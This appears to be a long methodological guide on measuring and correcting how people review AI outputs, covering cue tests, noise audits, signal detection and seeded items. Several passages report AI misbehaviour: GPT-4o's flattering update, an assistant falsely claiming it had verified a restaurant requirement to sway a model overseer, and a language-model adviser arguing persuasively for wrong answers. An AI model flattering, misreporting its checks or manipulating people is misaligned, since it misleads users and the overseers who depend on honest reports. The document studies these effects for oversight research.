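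The equation follows from regression, which splits both the ratings and true quality into a part that the cues predict and a remainder. When ratings and quality are both on a standard scale, their correlation is the average of their product. Regression makes each remainder uncorrelated with the cues, so the product of either predicted part and the other variable's remainder averages to zero. The average product of the two predicted parts gives the first term, and that of the two remainders gives the second.

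Suppose Re is 0.8 throughout.

| Reviewer | Rs | G | C | Accuracy r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.28 |
| More consistent | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Better rule | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Better rule and more consistent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Starting point with extra knowledge | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| More consistent with extra knowledge | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
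| Backwards rule | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.28 |
| Backwards rule, more consistent | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.36 |

This reviewer would gain much more from a better rule than from applying the current one more consistently. If the rule is backwards, applying it consistently makes the verdicts worse. A manager who measures only whether reviewers agree with themselves could therefore reward the wrong people.

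Consistency is also less valuable when a reviewer has extra knowledge. A reviewer who notices something valid that isn't on the list will look inconsistent, because the listed cues can't predict those verdicts. In the table, making this reviewer follow the listed cues more closely brings no gain, because the reviewer then makes less use of that extra knowledge.

But C measures only what is valid and not captured by the regression. It could come from an unlisted cue, from fact-checking, or from a sensible combination of listed cues that the equation treats separately. The calculation also requires a defensible measure of true quality, which many comparison tasks lack.

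### Changing one cue at random

To test whether a cue affects verdicts, a researcher can make two versions of each output that differ only in that cue, then randomly choose which one a reviewer sees. Anthropic's trial used coin flips in this way to test the effect of the agent's opinion.

1. Choose one cue, such as the presence of a citation.
2. Take a set of outputs whose correctness is known, and make a version of each with the cue and a version without it.
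3. Have someone else check that nothing else has changed. A language model asked to add a citation may also rewrite the sentence to sound more certain.
4. Give each reviewer one version of each output, chosen at random, among their ordinary work.
5. Compare how often each reviewer accepts outputs with the cue and without it, separately for right and wrong outputs.

If a reviewer accepts 80% of the outputs with a citation and 60% of those without, the citation raised acceptance by about 20 percentage points, allowing for random variation. This estimate doesn't require knowing why the reviewer accepted any particular output. Making the same comparison among only the wrong outputs shows how many more errors the cue would let through.

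For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size in one reviewer, that person has to judge about 80 outputs of each kind. Detecting a 10-point effect, such as 75% against 65%, takes about 330 of each. Combining a whole team's verdicts means each reviewer can judge fewer outputs, but the average can hide opposite rules. If half the team trusts citations and the other half distrusts them equally, the average effect is zero.

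This method can't show whether the cue is valid. The experiment deliberately adds citations to right and wrong answers alike, which removes any link between citations and quality. In ordinary work that link may well exist, so a reviewer who responds strongly to citations could be using a good rule. The results may also not apply to larger changes than the one tested, or to reviewers who realise that someone has edited the outputs.

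### Finding cues that nobody listed

Neither method will find a cue that nobody has thought of. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) developed a way to look for such cues in judges' decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial. They trained a model to predict the decisions from defendants' mugshots. The mugshots alone accounted for up to half of the variation that their models could predict.

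To find out what the model had learned, the researchers used software to alter faces gradually so that the predicted chance of jail rose or fell. They showed people pairs of these faces and asked what differed. People named two features that earlier research had largely overlooked: how well-groomed the person looked and how full their face was. Judges were less likely to jail people who scored high on either.

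For AI outputs, a team could train a model to predict verdicts from the full text, have a language model rewrite answers to raise or lower the prediction, and ask people to describe the changes. The software that Movva, Milli and colleagues used on preference data has a similar aim. Both approaches need many verdicts and produce only candidate rules. People may mislabel a difference they see, and a feature that predicts verdicts may not cause them, so the team would still have to test the named cue by varying it at random.

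### Testing one rule on 200 outputs

Once a team knows a reviewer's rule, it can test the rule without the reviewer. Suppose the rule is to reject any answer without a citation. The team checks whether 200 new answers are right, including those the rule would reject, and finds that 40 are wrong.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No citation: reject | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Citation: accept | 25 | 115 | 140 |
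| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The rule catches 15 of the 40 errors (38%) and rejects 45 of the 160 good answers (28%). Rejecting 60 answers at random would catch 12 errors on average, so the rule adds only about three. Someone who remembers the 15 catches may still think it works well.

Even that advantage could be luck. Of the answers without a citation, 25% are wrong, compared with 18% of those with one. If citations had nothing to do with accuracy, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear in about a quarter of such samples. Testing reliably for a difference this small would require about 1,300 outputs.

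Taken at face value, the rule gives the correct verdict on 130 of the 200 outputs, while accepting everything would give 160. Rejecting the answers without a citation prevents 15 errors but loses 45 good answers, so it is worthwhile only if an error does more than three times as much harm as losing a good answer. If an error does more than 4.6 times as much harm, rejecting everything is better still, because the answers with citations include 115 good ones and 25 errors.

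A team that can have an expert check some answers would do better to use the cue to choose which ones. If it sends the expert the 60 answers without a citation, it can expect to find 15 errors, compared with 12 in a random 60. The gain is small, but the team doesn't throw away any good answers.

The test needs outputs that weren't used to come up with the rule, because a rule almost always fits the cases that suggested it. If checking all 200 is too much work, the team can check a random sample from each row and scale up the results.

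### Rules that work

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that simple rules can improve a judgment by ignoring information. One of his examples is "take the best", a rule for deciding which of two options ranks higher. The person compares the options on the most valid cue and chooses the one that does better, moving to the next cue only if they tie.

In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) tested take the best on 20 real data sets, on subjects such as school dropout rates. Multiple regression did slightly better on the data used for fitting, with 77% correct against 75%. On new cases, take the best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%. Regression estimates a weight for every cue, and with few cases it partly fits noise. A rule that uses only the order of the cues is less prone to this.

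This is a good reason not to dismiss a reviewer's rule for being crude. But these tests used cases with known answers to determine which cue was best. A reviewer who doesn't find out whether past judgments were right may put a useless cue first.

Kahneman and Klein (2009) reached a similar conclusion in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, and Klein had studied experts such as firefighters who make good decisions quickly. They agreed that an intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains regular cues to what will happen and the person has had enough practice with good feedback to learn them. They also agreed that a person's confidence is not a reliable sign that these conditions hold.

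People who often write with ChatGPT and can spot articles it wrote probably meet both conditions, at least until the model changes. A programmer who sees within seconds whether suggested code runs may meet them for obvious bugs, but not for security flaws that show up months later. A reviewer can therefore have sound intuitions about one kind of error and poor ones about another.

Allegheny County's hotline workers provide evidence from real decisions. Until February 2019, a fault in their screening tool made some risk scores wrong, often because the software counted items in a family's records as zero. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they could see the correct records in the county's databases.

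*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have given. It used regression to account for differences between cases, supervisors and months. Workers were more likely to recommend an investigation if the score on the screen was too low, which suggests they were using other information to make up for the error. An earlier study by De-Arteaga and colleagues found the same pattern with simpler methods.

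The workers' ability to compensate didn't clearly depend on experience, although workers who had started before the tool arrived followed its scores less closely and recommended more investigations overall. The study can't identify which cues the workers used. It also measures their decisions against the corrected score, which is a better prediction but not a record of what happened to the child. But it shows that people can catch a system's errors without knowing that anything is wrong, if they have information the system has lost.

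Some useful intuitions are too vague to count as rules. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had done well in automated tests and a trial with a small share of users, but that some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly "off". OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision. None of its pre-release tests had specifically measured flattery, so the testers had apparently noticed a cue that the tests didn't cover.

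We can't judge how reliable such feelings are from one correct warning, because nobody has published how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out fine. A company could find out by recording every such comment before a release and comparing it with what happened afterwards. A complaint from several experienced testers is a good reason to delay a release long enough to ask which answers bothered them and to test what those answers have in common.

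## Measuring drift across reviewers and over time

After testing one person's rule, a team still has to find out how much a verdict depends on who gives it and when. The team can give several reviewers the same outputs to see how far they differ. It can also mix outputs with known answers into ordinary work to see whether a reviewer's standard is changing.

### Three kinds of disagreement

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe a study in which criminal sentences averaged seven years, but the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. They call such unwanted variation noise and divide it into three kinds. Level noise comes from differences in overall severity. Pattern noise, often the largest of the three, comes from differences in how people rank the cases, as when a tough judge goes easy on certain offences and a lenient one is hard on repeat offenders. Occasion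 noise is variation in the same person's judgment of the same case, for example because they are tired or in a hurry.

Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the arithmetic:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Bias is the average error, and each kind of noise is a standard deviation. Wahid and colleagues count occasion noise as part of pattern noise, but an audit can separate it from the rest by asking people to judge some cases twice.

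To see where personal rules fit in, suppose three reviewers rate four answers from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Dana | Eli | Fay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with citations | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Weak, with citations | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Good, without citations | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Weak, without citations | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewer's average | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Dana's ratings average a point higher than Eli's and Fay's average a point lower, which is level noise. But the three agree completely about answers without citations. Dana is more generous than Eli only when an answer has citations, which is also the only time Fay is harsher. If this pattern holds next month, it is stable pattern noise, the main effect of personal rules on ratings. Here the rules also cause all the level noise. A manager who told Dana to be stricter and Fay to be more lenient would miss that they differ only over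 citations.

If all three reviewers had Dana's rule, they would agree perfectly, so there would be bias but no noise. If Dana dropped the rule between two rounds of an audit, the change would look like occasion noise.

### A small audit

Companies can measure noise by giving the same case to many people and comparing their answers. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an investment firm that asked its analysts to value one company from the same accounts. On average, any two analysts' valuations differed by 44%, far more than the firm's leaders expected. People have to answer alone, because a group that discusses a case first tends to converge on the boss's opinion.

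A team that reviews AI outputs could do this on a small scale:

1. Choose 100 outputs at random from ordinary work and have eight reviewers accept or reject each one without consulting each other.
2. A few weeks later, put 40 of the same outputs back into each reviewer's queue without saying so.
3. Record every verdict with the reviewer's name and the date.

For accept-or-reject verdicts, the rate at which two reviewers disagree is on average twice the square of the total noise, so the disagreement rate is easy to divide up, as in this invented example.

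| Measurement | Result | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| How often two reviewers disagree about an output, averaged over all pairs | 30% | All the noise |
| How often reviewers reverse their own verdict when an output comes back | 12% | Occasion noise |
| Twice the variance of the reviewers' acceptance rates (a standard deviation of 10 points, so 2 × 0.1²) | 2% | Level noise |
| The remainder (30 − 12 − 2) | 16% | Stable pattern noise |

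More than half of the disagreement in this team comes from stable patterns, so it would be worth finding out what rules people use. Without the repeated outputs, the team couldn't have told those patterns apart from people changing their minds, which can happen often, as it did within three days in the study of models that remember conversations.

The direction of the reversals also matters. If about half go from reject to accept and half go the other way, reviewers are varying around a steady standard. If 10 of the 12 points go from reject to accept, the team has become more lenient.

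The team's 12% is fairly precise, with a margin of error of about four points, because it is based on 320 comparisons (40 repeats for each of eight people). For one reviewer's 40 repeats, the margin is about ten points, which is too wide to identify who is inconsistent. The gap between rounds is a compromise, because people may remember their verdicts after a few days and may have learned something new after several months.

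*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar analysis to real labels. Four annotators had labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, and had explained their decisions. Two months later they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. The annotators differed in strictness about as much as the items differed in difficulty. The estimates imply that a judge of average strictness would accept about 90% of typical labels, compared with 76% for a judge one standard deviation stricter and 97% for a judge one standard deviation more lenient. Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's work more often than their general strictness would predict.

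That last result looks like a difference of interpretation, but Chew and colleagues warn that two people can agree consistently because they share a shortcut, such as relying too much on words that appear in both sentences. Shared training or expertise would have the same effect. An audit can therefore show stable patterns, but finding the rule behind them requires interviews, regression or an experiment.

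Keeping only the majority verdict can spoil an audit. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), which checked 13 datasets used to validate AI judges, notes that merging the annotators' answers into one destroys the evidence that they differed. Two of the datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, include only the three annotators, out of up to five, who agreed most, which makes the annotators look more consistent than they were.

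Another mistake is to count real differences between outputs as noise. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 100 statements, where everyone agrees that 60 are plausible and 40 are not. One formula for pattern noise, the standard deviation of the average label across statements, gives 0.49 here, even though everyone agrees on every label.

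### Separating ability from leniency

An audit of disagreement can't show who is right. If the team knows the correct verdicts for some outputs, it can use signal detection theory to measure separately how well a reviewer tells good outputs from bad ones and how strict their criterion is. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed this approach for people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

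The theory assumes that every output makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Bad outputs cause more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold for rejection will let some bad outputs through or catch some good ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives these standard formulas for people who check AI-assisted work:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

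H is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer rejects, and F is the share of good outputs they reject. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average good output and the average bad one, in standard deviations of suspicion. The criterion, c, is the position of the reviewer's threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages. The reviewer is lenient if c is positive and strict if it is negative.

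Suppose a reviewer at first rejects 80% of bad outputs and 20% of good ones, which gives a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and a c of 0. Months later, the same reviewer rejects only 60% of bad outputs. The drop could have several explanations.

| Period | Bad outputs rejected | Good outputs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Later, if only more lenient | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 0.58 |
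| Later, if less able and somewhat more lenient | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Later, if only less able | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |

In the second row, d′ has hardly changed. The reviewer can still tell good outputs from bad ones about as well as before, but now needs to be more suspicious before rejecting an output. The catch rate alone can't distinguish this from the other two possibilities, so the team also has to know how many good outputs the reviewer rejects.

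Overall accuracy can be misleading here. If 10% of outputs are bad, the reviewer who became more lenient went from 80% correct verdicts to 89%, because most outputs are good and the reviewer now wrongly rejects fewer of them. But the share of bad outputs the reviewer approves has doubled, from 20% to 40%.

Greater leniency isn't necessarily a mistake. The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does:

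β = (good outputs ÷ bad outputs) × (cost of rejecting a good one ÷ cost of missing a bad one)

best c = ln(β) ÷ d′

If 10% of outputs are bad and a missed error costs nine times as much as a needless rejection, β is 1 and the best c is 0, which is where this reviewer started. If the system then improves so that only 4% are bad, the best c is about 0.59, so the reviewer's shift would be almost exactly right. If 10% are still bad, the same shift raises the total cost of mistakes by a fifth.

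The formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for good and bad outputs. They fail when a reviewer catches everything or nothing, because z is then infinite. The usual fix is to add half a case to the count and one to the total, so ten catches out of ten become 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. With so few cases, though, d′ and c depend heavily on that adjustment.

### Criterion shifts in AI overseers

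*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied this analysis to five language models that checked another assistant's work. In each of 19 tasks, the assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all the user's requirements or failed one of them. The checking model also saw customer reviews, including one that revealed the failure. The researchers varied only whether each review named its restaurant and how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its answer. In the most elaborate version, the assistant falsely claimed to have verified the requirement that the restaurant failed.

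The overseers caught nearly all the errors in every condition, so such claims did not make them less careful. But when the reviews didn't name the restaurant, the overseers rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no account of the checking and 60% with the most elaborate one, and c moved from −0.94 to −1.58. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, which would look like a loss of ability if accuracy were the only measure.

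The estimate of d′ rose slightly, from 2.42 to 2.68, but the overseers missed no errors in the more elaborate conditions. The later figure therefore depends on the adjustment for perfect scores and can't rule out a change in ability. False rejections clearly increased either way. If misses and false rejections do equal harm, the total harm rises by about half.

The models differed a lot. Qwen3-next-80b's rate of rejecting correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, and it was almost as confident in its wrong rejections as in its correct acceptances. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Naming the restaurant in each review reduced false rejections, but for three of the five models the rate still rose as the claims became more elaborate.

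No people did these tasks, so human reviewers may not shift in the same direction. Explanations made people rely more on a chatbot, not less, and a hurried person could overlook the one customer review that revealed the error. A team can still use the same method to measure H and F for human reviewers before and after it changes something. It should measure each person separately, since an average would have hidden how differently these five overseers reacted.

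### How many seeded items a team needs

A team can measure H and F in ordinary work with seeded items, which are cases with known answers mixed in unannounced. The main difficulty is the number of items required. The table shows how many seeded errors one reviewer must judge in each of two periods for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in their catch rate, using a two-sided test at the 5% level.

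| Fall in catch rate | Seeded errors per period | Reviews per period with one seeded error in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 40% | 23 | 1,150 |
| 80% to 60% | 82 | 4,100 |
| 80% to 70% | 294 | 14,700 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,094 | 54,700 |

Someone who reviews 100 outputs a day would take 41 working days to review 4,100. Comparing two periods of that length would take the team about four months, and that is to detect that this person had gone from missing one error in five to missing two in five. Smaller changes are practically undetectable in one reviewer. Ten reviewers together would need only 410 reviews each per period, but changes in opposite directions could cancel out in their average.

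Detecting the matching fall in needless rejections, from 20% to 8%, takes another 131 outputs per period that are known to be good. These are easier to find because, when most outputs are good, an expert can check a random sample of ordinary work and count how many of the good ones the reviewer rejected.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a team tests each of its 20 reviewers at the 5% level every period, it will flag an average of one reviewer per period even when nobody has changed. A flagged reviewer should get a second batch of seeds before anyone draws conclusions.

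### Recognisable seeds and wrong answer keys

If reviewers can tell which items are seeded, they can check those more carefully than the rest, and their catch rate will look better than it is. Seeds can stand out because they come from an older model, have appeared before, or contain cruder mistakes than the system really makes. A team can run a simple check by showing some reviewers a mixed batch and asking them to guess which items are seeded. If they do clearly better than chance, the team needs new seeds. Errors that someone found earlier in real outputs are more realistic than invented ones, but they represent only the kinds of error that people notice.

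The answer key can also be wrong. Suppose one in ten of the seeds marked bad is really good, and one in ten of those marked good is really bad. A flawless reviewer would score 90%. A reviewer who rejects 80% of bad outputs and 20% of good ones would appear to reject 74% and 26%, and d′ would come out at 1.29 instead of 1.68. If the key has the same error rate in both periods, a large shift in the criterion will still be visible. But if the team replaces a correctly marked set of seeds with one that has these errors, the measured catch rate will drop from 80% to 74% even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

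Errors of this size are realistic. Kejriwal and colleagues found that noise in the labels of commonsense questions, such as whether a simple statement is plausible, changed ChatGPT's estimated performance by more than 4 percent and people's by almost 10 percent in some cases. The problem is more serious when the key comes from the reviewers' own majority verdicts. If most of them trust citations too much, the key will contain the same error, and a reviewer who doesn't make it will score lower.

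### When errors are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original finding by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

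*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift is probably smaller than that, since smaller studies found larger effects, but its direction was very consistent. Reading an AI's answer is different from searching an image, but if the analogy holds, reviewers of a system that is nearly always right will miss more of its errors without having lost any skill.

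Feedback after every case made the shift larger, presumably because people kept learning that there had been nothing to find. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories can drift in the opposite direction, widening a category to include milder cases when its members become rare. A reviewer who never learns the right answers might similarly start rejecting flaws they used to let pass when the model improves. In search tasks, withholding feedback seems to weaken or remove the usual shift but not reliably reverse it.

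Seeded items can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. If 2% of a system's outputs are wrong, adding one seeded error in 50 roughly doubles the number of errors a reviewer meets. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested a stronger version of this with 290 people looking for cancerous "blast" cells on a medical labelling app. Two thirds of the images were ordinary work, of which 20% showed blasts. The rest were seeds, and people were shown the right answer after responding to each one. When 20% of the seeds showed blasts, people missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts in their ordinary work and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the other cells. When half of the seeds showed blasts, they missed fewer and wrongly flagged more, although the ordinary images had not changed.

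Seeds without feedback may have a weaker effect. Either way, a team that wants to compare two periods should keep the proportion of seeds and the share of bad seeds the same in both, or it may cause the drift it detects. Seeding also does not guarantee better detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra targets into a screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image.

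A second opinion helps less when everyone's criterion has shifted in the same direction. Epping and colleagues also analysed an experiment in which students knew that only 10% of the cells were blasts. Individual students missed 51% of the blasts, and majority votes of seven students missed even more, because a majority vote amplifies any mistake that most people make. Someone running a noise audit could easily have mistaken the students' agreement for reliability.

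Beliefs about the error rate can also affect how hard a reviewer looks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers checked financial summaries, 30% of which contained errors. When told that the rate was 3%, they looked up about seven fewer figures per summary. This is not direct evidence about people, but a team could test for the same effect in human reviewers by telling randomly chosen reviewers different things about a new system's accuracy.

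### When the system changes

So far we have considered changes in the reviewer while the system stays the same. But the system can change too, and an update can make a good rule bad overnight, even if the new version is better overall.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game built for online workers. An AI called Marvin labelled objects on an assembly line as defective or not. Players could accept the label, which earned 4 cents if right and cost 16 cents if wrong, or pass up the reward and have the object checked. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to discover where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

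After 75 of the 150 rounds, some players got a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. For one group, the update only removed errors, so a Marvin that had failed on all blue squares might now fail only on small ones. The rule "don't trust it on blue squares" was then too cautious but still safe, and these players did better. For another group, the new version failed on different objects. These players earned less than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new rule.

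Keeping an old rule after an update can lose a player most of their earnings. A player who knows exactly where the old version fails accepts 80 of every 100 answers, all of them right, and earns $3.20. Suppose the new version makes only 15 errors, but all on objects the player has learned to trust. A player who keeps the old rule will then accept 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earn 20 cents.

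Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. In the example it is 65 out of 80, or 81%. They also trained models on real data about reoffending, credit and deaths in hospital, first with 200 records and then with 5,000. The versions trained on 5,000 records predicted better in every case, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. Developers can raise the score by penalizing new errors during training. Judging by the experiments, a small penalty lowers accuracy only slightly, but reaching a high score can lower it a lot.

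The players learned from their earnings after every decision. Reviewers who get no feedback on outcomes can't do this, so they might keep an outdated rule for much longer. Some of Allegheny County's hotline workers held a belief about allegations that was years out of date, and the reader who took informal writing as a sign of a human author kept doing so after the model changed.

After an update, a team can keep some of its old seeds and add new ones made from the new version's errors to distinguish changes in the system from changes in the reviewer.

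| Errors caught before the update | Old seeds caught after it | New seeds caught after it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | The reviewer's rule still works |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | The rule misses the new version's errors |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | The reviewer has become more lenient or less able |

The second result could also mean that the new errors are harder for anyone to find. The team can check by giving the same seeds to experts with plenty of time. If the experts find most of them, the reviewer is probably looking for the wrong things.

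Collecting enough seeds from ordinary work may take months, and by then the developer may have updated the system again. The team can get an earlier answer by having reviewers judge a separate batch of the new version's outputs in the first week, although people may be more careful when they know it is a test. The team can also count how often the cues in its most common rules still predict errors in those outputs, which doesn't require the reviewers.

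## Correcting rules with feedback and training

After a team finds that a reviewer's rule lets errors through, it still has to get the reviewer to change the rule. The obvious way is to tell reviewers the right answer after they decide. Reviewers do learn from this, but often not what the team intended.

### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on how people learn whether to trust an adviser. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, right or wrong.

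The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. As feedback, some groups learned the right answer after each conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Switched if adviser had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
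|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended on a question that participants felt very unsure about, so it was easy to change their minds. The adviser's record affected whether they switched answers only when they had received feedback. Even with feedback, 61% switched to the answer of an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row, compared with about 40% expected from guessing alone.

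The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or no feedback and ended with a much harder test. On the last question, which participants had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer if the adviser had always been right before, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The always-wrong adviser seems to have persuaded more people when there was no feedback, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

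Some participants in this experiment saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. Hints persuaded fewer people, but they too were more persuasive when their source had a good record. With feedback, 25% of participants followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Participants may have just learned whether the adviser's answer was a valid cue, without forming a relationship with the adviser.

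The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, and all 263 people who received advice got feedback. A perfect record helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisers, perhaps because the humans often explained right answers badly. The AI also persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had any record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI tends to start high, and that people lose it when feedback shows them the AI's errors.

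### Reviewing without an answer key

If reviewing works the same way, people who never learn the right answers could use a bad system for a long time without trusting it any less. The experiments can't show what happens over months, since each participant had only five short conversations. Participants earned nothing for being right, and most AI outputs don't come from a system told to mislead. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how many bad outputs a reviewer would accept. The comparison between groups is more useful, because it shows that four errors in a row had no detectable effect on trust unless someone pointed them out.

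Participants without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the always-right adviser persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while the always-wrong one persuaded only 53%. Participants also estimated that the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes. But those who had resisted false claims were no more suspicious of the adviser on the last question. Perhaps they were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

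A team could use such doubts by asking reviewers to flag any output they thought was wrong. An expert would check a sample of the flagged outputs, and everyone would hear how many were wrong. The expert should also check some outputs that nobody flagged, or the feedback will be one-sided.

Feedback also has a drawback. In the third experiment, when the adviser had always been right before, 67% of the people with feedback gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those without. The people with feedback had good reason to trust the adviser, but it was wrong this time. Reviewers of a system that is nearly always right face the same problem, because they can't identify the outputs to doubt from its overall record.

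### More trust, but little more accuracy

Earlier work also found that feedback changes how far people rely on an AI, and that explanations change it less. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked 1,511 people to predict how likely couples were to want a second date after a speed date. Participants predicted alone, saw the prediction of a model with about 79% accuracy, and could then revise their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the features that most influenced the model's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Some found out after each revision whether the couple had gone on a second date.

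The researchers measured reliance as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) ÷ (AI's prediction − first prediction)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI predict 80% and moves to 60% has a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the AI and 1 if they adopt its prediction. It is above 1 if they move past the AI's prediction and negative if they move away from it.

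Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both of the study's experiments. Explanations raised it by 0.09 to 0.15, but not reliably. Feedback clearly improved accuracy in only one experiment, where it reduced errors by about 0.16 standard deviations, and explanations did not improve accuracy in either.

This may be partly because people overreacted to feedback. The share of predictions that went further than the AI's rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from the AI's rose from 3% to 7%. Going a little further than the AI was harmless on average, but going more than about twice as far was harmful, and so was moving away. People who had followed the AI and done worse as a result tended to trust it less on the next couple of predictions, and made larger errors on them.

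That reaction gives too much weight to one case, since a model that is right 79% of the time will be wrong about one time in five. Feedback after every decision gives people many chances to make this mistake. A summary over many cases, like the single accuracy figure in Lu and Yin's second experiment, may be safer. But a summary, like a good record, doesn't show where the system fails.

### Teaching with chosen examples

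*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) describes a method meant to teach people where an AI fails by showing them a few well-chosen cases. The method assumes that people judge a new case by recalling similar ones. If the new case is close enough to an example from training, they apply its lesson. Otherwise they fall back on whatever rule they had before.

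To choose the examples, an algorithm needs cases with known answers and an estimate of how often people get each one wrong. It first works out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right on each case. Then it proceeds as follows.

1. Consider every case as a possible example, together with a region of similar cases around it.
2. Discard any region where trusting the AI is right for some cases and wrong for others.
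3. Calculate how many mistakes a person would avoid by learning the lesson of each remaining region.
4. Add the example that avoids the most mistakes, assume that the person has learned it, and repeat.

The algorithm doesn't choose examples that people already handle well, because teaching those prevents no mistakes. It doesn't try every combination of examples, but Mozannar and colleagues prove that it achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction in mistakes. For example, if people make 30 mistakes without training and the best nine examples would reduce this to 10, the algorithm's nine will reduce it to about 17 or fewer. The proof assumes an ideal learner who remembers every lesson and applies it to exactly the right region.

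Real people have to work out the region for themselves. In training, they answer a question and then see the right answer and the AI's answer. Next they see two similar cases, one just inside the region and one just outside it, and a list of words typical of the region. Finally they write a rule describing this kind of case and whether to trust the AI on it. Writing the rule makes them think about the lesson and gives them notes to consult later. It also lets a team read and check a personal rule.

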